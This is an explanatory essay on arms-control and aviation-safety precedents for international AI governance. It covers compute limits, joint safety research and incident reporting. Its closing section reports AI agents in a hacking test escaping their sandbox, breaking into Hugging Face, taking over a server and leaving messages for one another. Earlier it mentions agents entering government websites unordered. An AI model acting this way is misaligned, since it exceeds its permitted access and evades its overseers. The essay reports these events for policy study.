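| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: states agreed limits and checked them by satellite | Warships and combat aircraft: states agreed some limits, relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted close inspection, because nuclear plants reveal little about other forces | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements limiting them |

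The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception in the bottom right corner, and it has no inspections.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and space launches. Later it put its missiles in silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads, so American analysts could distinguish them. Satellite technology, by contrast, became harder to tell from weapons. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that the US Space Shuttle count as an anti-satellite weapon, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

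General-purpose AI is widely integrated, and its military and commercial uses are hard to distinguish. A military system and a commercial one may run on the same model, and an inspector could not tell them apart without seeing inside the software, which neither an army nor a company wants to show. The number of uses is still growing, so integration will probably get worse.

Limiting training compute may partly solve this problem. If a limit applied to every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not need to know whether the model was for a bank or an army. Lamberth and Scharre note that Cold War negotiators did something similar when they restricted whole classes of missile, because a rule against only nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check.

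However, a broad rule also forbids useful things. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been much easier to monitor than a ban on military ones but would obviously have harmed civilian life. In the small model, suppose each side loses civilian benefits worth 1 per period under a broad limit on AI, so that mutual restraint yields 2 instead of 3. With k = 0 and δ = 0.9, the gain from cheating rises to 3 and the advantage of the deal over the race falls to 1 per period. The condition becomes 9p ≥ 3 and the required p triples to 1/3, so a broad limit may need more monitoring even though it is easier to monitor.

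### What states want and what they can manage

Lamberth and Scharre argue that whether states want restraint depends on a weapon's military value, which counts against control, and its "perceived horribleness", which counts in favour. Horribleness includes cruelty, indiscriminate harm and a tendency to destabilise relations between states. Military value usually outweighs horribleness, which is why most of the world has given up chemical weapons but the nuclear powers have kept their far more horrible bombs. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control tends to succeed with weapons that are not especially valuable.

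Frontier AI ranks high in value, close to nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing on how states might check one another, notes that major powers increasingly treat it as a national security priority. Its ranking for horribleness is uncertain because people disagree about the worst dangers and nobody has seen them happen.

States that want restraint must also be able to carry it out. Lamberth and Scharre list four conditions that make this possible: a clear rule, the ability to comply with it, the ability to verify that others comply, and a small number of states whose participation is essential. They wrote mainly about military uses of AI, but the conditions apply to frontier models too.

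Clear rules matter because states look for loopholes. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany could claim to be following the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A rule against "dangerous AI" would be far too vague. A compute threshold is much clearer, though a developer might split one training run into several smaller ones to stay under it.

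States may be unable to comply with an agreement even when they want to, and this is a serious weakness. Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers went off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and both sides soon abandoned restraint. An AI agreement could break down in a similar way. OpenAI's agents have already got into government websites without orders from anyone in Washington, and a rival might not believe that such an intrusion was an accident.

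Software is especially hard to verify because a state can change it as soon as inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre, like other writers who would monitor hardware instead, see more promise in controlling chips, which have a concentrated supply chain.

The small number of states involved is what most favors an agreement on frontier AI. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement could begin with two parties, as SALT did. But two parties may not be enough for long. Lamberth and Scharre report that open versions of the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a training run would need only about a sixth of the original compute after two years.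 More countries could then afford it, and the agreement would need more members or a lower threshold.

### Whether fear of losing control changes the payoffs

All of this assumes that a state benefits from winning a race. That may be wrong if people could lose control of a sufficiently advanced AI system, because a state that pulled ahead in secret might be the first to lose control.

Suppose both governments come to believe this, and the payoff for mutual racing falls from 1 to 0 and the payoff for secret cheating from 5 to 4. With k = 0 and δ = 0.9, restraint now needs a p of only 1/27. With k = 4, the workable range of monitoring widens from 1/6–1/3 to about 0.04–0.71. If the payoff for cheating fell below 3, neither state would want to cheat on a rival that was holding back. Each would only need to be confident that the other shared its belief. Game theorists call this an assurance game,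 and here a hotline or a joint study might provide much of the assurance that inspectors provide in arms control.

There is some evidence of shared fear. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that China's account of the September meeting between Xi and Trump affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". It also reports that the two countries agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Lamberth and Scharre also mention rulers who tried to ban weapons that threatened their own power, as popes did with the crossbow. An AI system that no government could control would likewise threaten every ruler, including the one whose country built it.

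But the employees who signed that letter do not make policy, and the leaders who do have also said the opposite. War on the Rocks quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A government can sincerely fear uncontrolled AI and still conclude that it must build the technology first, because it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Such a government fears its rival's project rather than its own, so its payoff for building in secret stays at 5.

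Fear can also weaken the threat meant to enforce the deal. In the example with lower payoffs, racing has a payoff of 0, which is no better than being cheated. A state that catches its rival cheating then gains nothing by carrying out its threat to resume the race, and the rival may count on being forgiven. The condition p ≥ 1/27 assumes that the threat is believable, so it probably makes restraint look easier than it is. Governments would need another penalty that they would be willing to use, such as a trade sanction.

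The most serious objection is that a lead in AI might last. Daley accepts that a large enough lead could give its owner a durable and decisive advantage, in which case the leading state would have no reason to join a monitoring scheme, even if the state behind wanted one. Suppose a state that cheats undetected for one period wins the race permanently and gets 5 in every period afterwards. With k = 0 and δ = 0.9, cheating is worth 50 − 36p and keeping the deal is worth 30, so p must be at least 5/9, five times the original requirement. If the lead were already decisive by the time the rival found out, cheating would be worth 50 whatever the value of p, so monitoring could not deter it.

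Much therefore depends on whether governments expect a lead to last, and nobody can prove to them in advance whether it will. Daley thinks cooperation is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would become permanent. Even then, he first considers a more modest agreement than a cap, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. A state that broke this agreement would gain some surprise, but its rival would still be developing AI too, so the temptation to cheat should be smaller than under a cap, and less monitoring might be enough.

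## Joint safety research between rivals

Governments that refuse any limit on AI, or even a requirement to declare large training runs, may still agree to study safety together. But joint research requires each side's experts to look closely at the other's technology, so it involves a smaller version of the trade-off between monitoring and exposure. American, Soviet, Russian and Chinese scientists have been dealing with this trade-off since the 1960s, and the records of their work are detailed enough to show what each side had to reveal.

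### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the arming circuits until somebody enters the right code, so a thief or a rogue officer can't set the weapon off. The United States developed PALs around 1960, largely because it kept nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe.

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, with the Soviet Union. Most military technology is worth less once the enemy has it too, but PALs were an exception because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the transfer was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental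 escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. The paper takes the case from *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

Ding compares American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China, including efforts that failed. In Hatz's summary, the results depended on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. A country can share a simple lock by describing the idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch in the arming circuit would work, they could design their own. A complex safety feature has to fit a particular warhead, so the donor's engineers cannot help much without asking how the recipient's weapon works. The recipient can also infer things about the donor's weapons from the advice. Such help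 takes long technical cooperation, and neither side will risk exposing its secrets without some trust.

China also asked for American help with permissive action links (PALs). *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the request. Hecker writes as a participant, having directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. In 1982 Harold Agnew, one of his predecessors, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, the first Westerner to do so. His hosts raised the request with him, and he took it to Washington. According to Agnew, the Department of Energy refused because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

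That legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids helping non-nuclear states acquire nuclear weapons, but China is one of the five nuclear powers it recognises. The episode also fits Ding's explanation only loosely. Agnew recalled that officials cited a legal bar, not the complexity of the technology or distrust of China, though distrust may well have been the real reason.

By 1994 Los Alamos had concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked one-point safety, meaning that an accidental detonation of the high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. The warheads also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are harder to set off by accident, so China relied on strict handling rules. Both features are part of a warhead's design, so an American probably could not have advised on them without discussing that design. In a paper arguing for cooperation, Hecker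 and his colleagues also thought that China might by then have had Russian help with PALs. If they were right, the refusal excluded the United States from the exchange but did not prevent China from getting the locks.

Ding's two factors are hard to separate with so few cases. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the locks became more complicated, the partners changed and the Cold War ended, so any of these changes could have contributed to a failed transfer in the later period.

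### Two explosions in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. It stayed unratified for sixteen years, and for much of that time the two countries argued over how to measure a test's explosive power. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, based on readings from seismographs thousands of kilometres away.

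Seismographs record the strength of an explosion's waves, and analysts have to convert that into a yield. The magnitude m rises with the yield Y roughly as

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where a depends on the rock. Beneath the Nevada Test Site, hot rock absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on colder and harder rock, so the same explosion registers about 0.35 of a magnitude higher. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula there would overstate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like 290. American analysts did correct for the difference but disagreed about how much to subtract. They could settle it only with measurements of a Soviet explosion whose yield they knew, and for that they needed Soviet help.

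The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the near end upwards, while a recorder sends pulses down it and times the echoes. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a bigger explosion. American officials put the uncertainty of CORRTEX at a factor of 1.3, against a factor of 2 for distant seismographs. On those figures, a 150-kiloton test would usually be measured at between 115 and 195 kilotons by CORRTEX, and between 75 and 300 by seismograph.

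Soviet officials preferred seismology, which kept foreigners away from their devices. Many Western seismologists sided with them, thinking that calibration would make seismology about as good as the CORRTEX cable. Critics of CORRTEX also pointed out that it cannot find a secret test, because somebody has to know in advance where to put the cable. They suspected the administration of favouring CORRTEX to delay a complete ban on testing.

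In December 1987 the two governments agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, which would try both methods on both sides' explosions. In January 1988 each sent a team to visit the other's test site, and at the end of May they signed the detailed terms in Moscow. On 17 August the United States exploded a device in Nevada while Soviet scientists took measurements alongside the Americans, and on 14 September the Soviet Union did the same for American scientists near Semipalatinsk. Both countries chose yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, and each also recorded the explosions at seismic stations on its own territory and shared the records.

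The visitors had to learn the exact place, depth and time of the explosion and the kind of rock around it, but not how the device worked. The two governments also gave each other the yields of some earlier tests for calibration. A cable that close to the device can pick up its electrical signals, which might reveal something about its design, so the host could fit equipment that blocked them.

The governments kept most of the measurements confidential. Outside seismologists who studied the Soviet explosion found that distant seismic stations and the cables gave similar yields, which supported the Soviet view of seismology without discrediting CORRTEX. The protocols that George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 1 June 1990 allowed both methods. The other side could lay its cables at the site and use seismic stations inside the testing country for any test planned above 50 kilotons,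 and it could send inspectors to examine the rock for any test planned above 35 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, and it entered into force in December 1990.

By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, in October, so American scientists never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as one that helped advance arms control. That seems right about the technical dispute, but it is much less certain that the experiment changed the politics. Gorbachev had already accepted intrusive inspection in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and American scientists from a private environmental group had been running seismographs near Semipalatinsk since 1986 by arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two governments were already moving towards agreement, and such an experiment would have been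 much harder to arrange in 1983.

### Seismologists without a treaty

Some joint research moved more slowly but continued even when relations between the rivals were bad. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool seismic data to detect nuclear tests. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral states. They had no authority to negotiate a test ban, and no test-ban negotiations took place from 1980 until 1994.

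The group ran three large trials. In 1984 the participants exchanged simple readings, such as a wave's arrival time and strength. In 1991 they exchanged waveforms, the full record of how the ground moved, which let each country's scientists do their own analysis instead of trusting someone else's summary. The third trial, which began in 1995, operated much like a permanent monitoring service, and the negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty based their monitoring network on it.

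When negotiations on that treaty opened in 1994, the delegates therefore had a tested design and a group of specialists who had known each other for years. Unlike most weapons researchers, seismologists need to share data anyway to study earthquakes, so a government that sent its readings to Geneva gave away little it would otherwise have kept secret.

### The laboratories

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials worried that bombs, plutonium or unemployed weapons scientists might end up in the wrong hands. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another's sites in early 1992, and their scientists began with joint experiments in basic physics. From 1994 they also worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, with the United States paying for much of the equipment. To decide where to put a detector or a fence, American specialists had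 to see buildings that had been among the most secret in the Soviet Union. The work continued for two decades. In December 2014, months after annexing Crimea, Russia told the United States that it would end most of the cooperation, and in 2016 it also suspended an agreement on nuclear research.

The Chinese programme was smaller and ended sooner. It grew out of visits that began in 1978, and Hecker gives much of the credit to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to China's bomb designers. From 1984 the US Department of Energy also trained Chinese specialists in safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material. By July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. They then set up China's system for accounting for nuclear material, starting with its first two nuclear power plants, and this was probably the clearest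 safety gain from these exchanges.

Hecker wanted to go further and work directly with China's weapons laboratories, as he was already doing in Russia. He visited their headquarters at Mianyang in October 1994, and his hosts proposed joint work on lasers, shock waves and computational physics as well as on safeguards. Yang had advised him to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing", but the US government combined the two roles. The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards, and a committee from six government bodies checked every contact. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

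The programme worked within those limits. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week at an institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials a complete system for protecting nuclear material. But Hecker says the close ties with the weapons scientists had already gone.

The laboratory programme ended because of the uproar over alleged Chinese espionage. A committee of the US House of Representatives, formed in 1998 to investigate the leak of missile technology through satellite launches, widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In its findings, known as the Cox Report, it concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. After *The New York Times* reported the alleged theft in March 1999, the government dismissed a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to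 one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him.

Some contact resumed later in narrower fields. The United States and China agreed in 2011 to build a nuclear security centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against nuclear terrorism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, reported that strategic competition had derailed the official work by 2026 (NTI, 2026). The organisation still brought experts from both countries together at the centre that July, but they came as private specialists, not government representatives.

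### Which AI research could rivals share?

In AI, researchers have been cooperating for years without waiting for their governments. American scholars who publish on AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country since 2017, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author at all. Bucknall and colleagues ask which parts of this work governments could sensibly join in. They judge each area by four risks:

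- The research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It might help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or computer networks.
- It might give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then apply these to four areas and find the first two in the table less challenging than the others.

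| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Proving how much compute a training run used | Partners learn about sensitive hardware, or hide a backdoor that lets them fake compliance |
| **Protocols** | Agreeing what a developer's safety plan must contain | States use the process to promote their own industries |
| **Infrastructure** | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Partners use it to build more capable models, or tamper with it |
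| **Evaluations** | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Testers reveal how to draw out dangerous abilities |

Verification suits joint research between rivals because it normally confirms a claim that somebody has already made. For example, a method for proving that a training run used a certain amount of compute does not improve the model. Protocols are also suitable because they mostly record what everybody already knows.

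Evaluations are harder to share because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance from a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. An evaluator who shares such a technique with a rival may improve the rival's models. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a way to measure their progress. These problems are much smaller when the test concerns false or biased answers, so Bucknall and colleagues do not reject joint evaluations altogether.

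The ranking reflects the informed judgement of 22 authors, who acknowledge that it does not weigh the benefits of each area. None of them lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so the ranking is one side's estimate of what both sides could accept. The 1988 experiment does support the favourable rating for verification. However, the two governments tested measuring equipment at places and times they had chosen, on explosions they had announced, and could keep everything else hidden. Inspectors at a working data centre would see far more, so the rating applies better to developing a verification method than to using it.

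Bucknall and colleagues suggest dealing with hidden backdoors by publishing the source code and paying outsiders to find faults in it. Arms controllers have addressed a related problem by using information barriers, devices that give inspectors a yes-or-no result without showing them the secret measurement.

### Tests that governments have run together

The most developed official cooperation so far is among friendly governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions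 presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, a pilot, in November 2024. They gave the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, questions on general academic knowledge, checked whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given, and tried it in several languages. They used Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot* testing software. The main lesson was that small differences in how the institutes ran a test could change the score. This matters because an agreement that relied on such scores would fail if two honest laboratories could not reproduce each other's results.

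A second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two models whose weights anyone can download. Some prompts asked for help with violent or non-violent crime, some asked for private information or copyrighted material, and others were attempts to bypass the models' safety rules. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The AI model that graded the answers was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so human reviewers had to check its work.

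In a third exercise, in mid-2025, the institutes tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The institutes focused on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models. The United States does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise.

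These governments are mostly allies or close partners, so their success is weak evidence about what rivals can do. But the exercises relied mainly on public material. The first two used models anyone could download, and the third took its tasks from published benchmarks. China could have taken part in much of this work without seeing secret information, and Mandarin was one of the languages tested.

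Chinese researchers took part in the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a conference in April 2025 and was published in May. More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended, including researchers from the leading American developers, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The document sorts safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. It also identifies areas where competing companies and countries have a common interest, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. A list of priorities is easy to sign because it commits nobody to funding or carrying out the work, and in that respect it is closer to the mandate given to the seismologists in Geneva than to the work they did afterwards.

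### Whether safety work gives too much away

Sceptics say that joint research leaks secrets and advances a rival's capabilities, and that the leading country has more to lose from both. The nuclear programmes provide some evidence on each point.

Secrets leaked to the United States as well as to China. At Lop Nur, Agnew picked up rock from the drill holes and gave it to Los Alamos to analyse. American scientists wanted to correct for how the ground there carried seismic waves, which they had struggled to do at Semipalatinsk. Of five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990, three had links to intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew it. He adds that his own visit in 1994 gave insight into China's weapons establishment "far beyond anything the U.S. had ever been given". China apparently thought the contacts were worth that much exposure.

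The charge of Chinese theft is harder to assess. The evidence came from an informant who approached the CIA in 1995 with details of the W-88, the warhead on American submarine missiles. The official programme held its first workshops in 1996 and began joint projects in 1997, so it can't have been the source. The dates don't rule out the less formal visits made since 1978. Hecker ran Los Alamos for much of that period and has an obvious interest in the answer, but the dates are at least compatible with his claim that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through its own work.

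Hecker writes that his hosts at Mianyang told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, on 7 October 1994, their colleagues conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling him. He cites a 2025 book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who found that this test demonstrated the main principles of a more advanced warhead, which later enabled China to put several warheads on one missile. China did claim a safety improvement, insensitive high explosives, but from a later test in July 1996. The American visitors did not cause either test, but a government has reason to ask what else a project is for when a rival describes it as safety research.

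The objection about capabilities is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but some AI safety techniques also improve a model's performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. The technique began largely as safety research and also made chatbots far more useful. Better control over an AI agent could have the same effect, because companies and armies will give more work to an agent that reliably does what they ask.

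The objection is weaker where the knowledge is already public, because a rival gains very little from an official meeting about a published method and a model that is free to download. It is strongest for unpublished training techniques and for tests of cyber or biological skills. Governments can leave those out, as the State Department left warhead physics out of the Chinese programme. However, Hecker had hoped that work on safeguards would build enough trust to move on to weapons safety, and it never did. An AI programme limited to harmless subjects may likewise never address the dangerous models that prompted it.

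The US government seems to think it can share testing methods and keep its lead. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November 2026, Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" as part of their new dialogue on "superintelligence", The Straits Times reported. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent had announced a similar protocol in May to keep the strongest models from criminals and other non-state actors. Bessent said then that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of the American lead.

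Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation one of the two areas that are harder for rivals to share, but exchanging best practices for evaluation could be closer to their category of protocols. American and Chinese testers could compare how often they repeat a test, how they keep its questions out of the training data, and how they check an AI grader against human reviewers. The safety institutes have already worked on some of this together, and a developer would learn little from it about building a stronger model. Exchanging prompts that get a model to help design a pathogen would give each side the material the other most needs to protect.

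## Accident investigation and incident reporting

Tests before release miss some faults, so safety also depends on what people learn when a system fails in use. Civil aviation has the most developed international procedure for this, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. It covers accidents and "serious incidents" that nearly became accidents. The procedure works well when every country involved wants to know the cause, but governments can't assume this with AI.

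### From a crash to a redesigned part

On 17 January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 from Beijing was about to land at Heathrow when both engines failed to deliver the extra thrust it needed. The plane came down on the grass about 300 metres short of the runway, and all 152 people on board survived.

Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation. It must quickly notify ICAO and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where the airline is based. Each of those countries may appoint an accredited representative, who takes part in the investigation with technical advisers. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch led the Heathrow inquiry. The airline and the aircraft's registration were also British, so the main foreign participant was the United States, where Boeing had designed and built the 777. The US National Transportation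 Safety Board (NTSB) sent a representative, whose team included people from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

Countries whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries have narrower rights. According to ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation*, their expert may visit the scene, see the facts the investigators have approved for release, follow progress and receive the final report. An accredited representative can also comment on the draft report and, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, ask for those comments to appear in the published version.

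The sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. ICAO (2018) stresses that these investigations do not apportion blame or liability, which courts can do separately. Boeing's engineers helped investigate a Boeing aircraft, which would be odd in a trial but makes sense in an accident investigation when few other people understand the fuel system.

The country leading the investigation must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days, which it may keep confidential. It must publish the final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise make an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) set out this timetable. The British investigators took just over two years. Such delays are still a problem. IATA, the airlines' trade association, complained about them in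 its review of 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

However, investigators can recommend changes before they finish. By September 2008 the British team thought that water in the cold fuel had frozen inside the pipes during the long flight. When the engines needed more fuel on the approach, the ice broke loose and clogged the heat exchangers, where hot oil warms the fuel. The team recommended interim measures, and regulators ordered new cold-fuel procedures for pilots of 777s with the same Rolls-Royce engines. In November one engine of a Delta Air Lines 777 lost power over Montana in a similar way but recovered after the crew reduced thrust. Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger to remove the small protruding tubes where the ice had collected, and regulators required airlines to fit the new part by January 2011.

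A safety recommendation is not binding, but the authority that receives one has 90 days to say what it will do or explain why it won't act. The recommended change becomes compulsory only if a regulator issues an airworthiness directive, which forbids airlines to fly the aircraft unless they comply. Other regulators normally adopt the directives of the country responsible for the design, so one directive can apply to most of the world's fleet.

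### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for reporting near misses, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore agreed to pay NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and has since received about two million reports.

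A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an incident report with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may phone to clarify something, then return the strip and remove identifying details from the report. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and put many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

The FAA may not use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported it within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, showed no lack of competence and had no other violation in the previous five years. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, especially if they think somebody else noticed the mistake. This incentive also makes the database a poor measure of how often mistakes happen.

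The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which US agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed in the late 1990s, tried to use accident and incident data to set priorities. It aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. Its members studied the main kinds of fatal accident, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimated how much risk each possible remedy would remove. They then agreed to adopt the most worthwhile remedies, including better terrain warnings and pilot training. By 2008 they reported an 83% reduction.

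That is impressive, but the members were judging their own work and had no comparison group. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft, and the FAA had separately ordered them to install terrain warning systems.

### What the accident rates show

ICAO's latest figures, in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, show a rate of 2.2 accidents per million departures in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2024. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, and their rate from 0.27 to 0.11 per million. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because an Air India crash in Ahmedabad killed 260 people, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes.

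One year's change shows little about whether flying is becoming safer. The accident rate was lower in 2023, at 1.87 (ICAO, 2025), than in 2025. Chance alone could also explain the fall in fatal accidents. If the underlying risk stayed at about seven a year, one year in six would have four or fewer and another one in six would have ten or more. The count also depends on how fatal accidents are defined, and IATA (2026) counted eight in 2025, twice as many as ICAO.

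The long-run fall in the risk of dying on a flight is far too large to be chance. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that one in 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide ended in death between 1968 and 1977, compared with one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better technology could explain much of the fall, and so could growth in air travel in countries that already had good airports and regulators, because adding safe flights lowers the average risk even if nothing else changes.

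But investigations produced some of that technology. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul strayed over Soviet territory, and a Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officials said the airliner had been on an American spying mission.

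Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders that autumn, but their government kept this secret. ICAO had to investigate without them, and in December it could only suggest that the crew had probably made a navigation error. In a memo that Russia released in 1992, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB worried that Western countries would use the recordings against the Soviet account. Russia then handed over the tapes, and in 1993 ICAO concluded after a second investigation that the crew had left the autopilot on a constant heading and failed to notice for more than five hours.

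In May 1984, ICAO members responded to the attack by adopting Article 3 bis, an amendment to the Chicago Convention that requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment did not have enough ratifications to enter into force until October 1998. It has not ended such attacks, and in 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 298 people.

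In July 1985, while the Soviet Union was still hiding the flight recorders, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed to connect their air traffic control centres at Anchorage, Khabarovsk and Tokyo so that controllers could identify and help a civil aircraft in trouble. The Soviet Union could agree to this because the connection revealed very little, whereas the recorders might have shown that Soviet forces had killed 269 people because of a mistake.

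Annex 13 had no way to make the Soviet Union hand over evidence. This problem could be worse for AI, because the developer of a misbehaving system usually holds most of the records of what happened.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It turned off some safeguards and gave AI agents a set of tasks called ExploitGym in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

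The dates in OpenAI's technical report show that the company had warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the server that supplied them with software. Staff took the server offline, and the next day they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Testing resumed on 7 July.

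These would be near misses in aviation, and they resemble United's escape before the TWA crash. But the information didn't even spread properly within OpenAI. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the server, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant that was.

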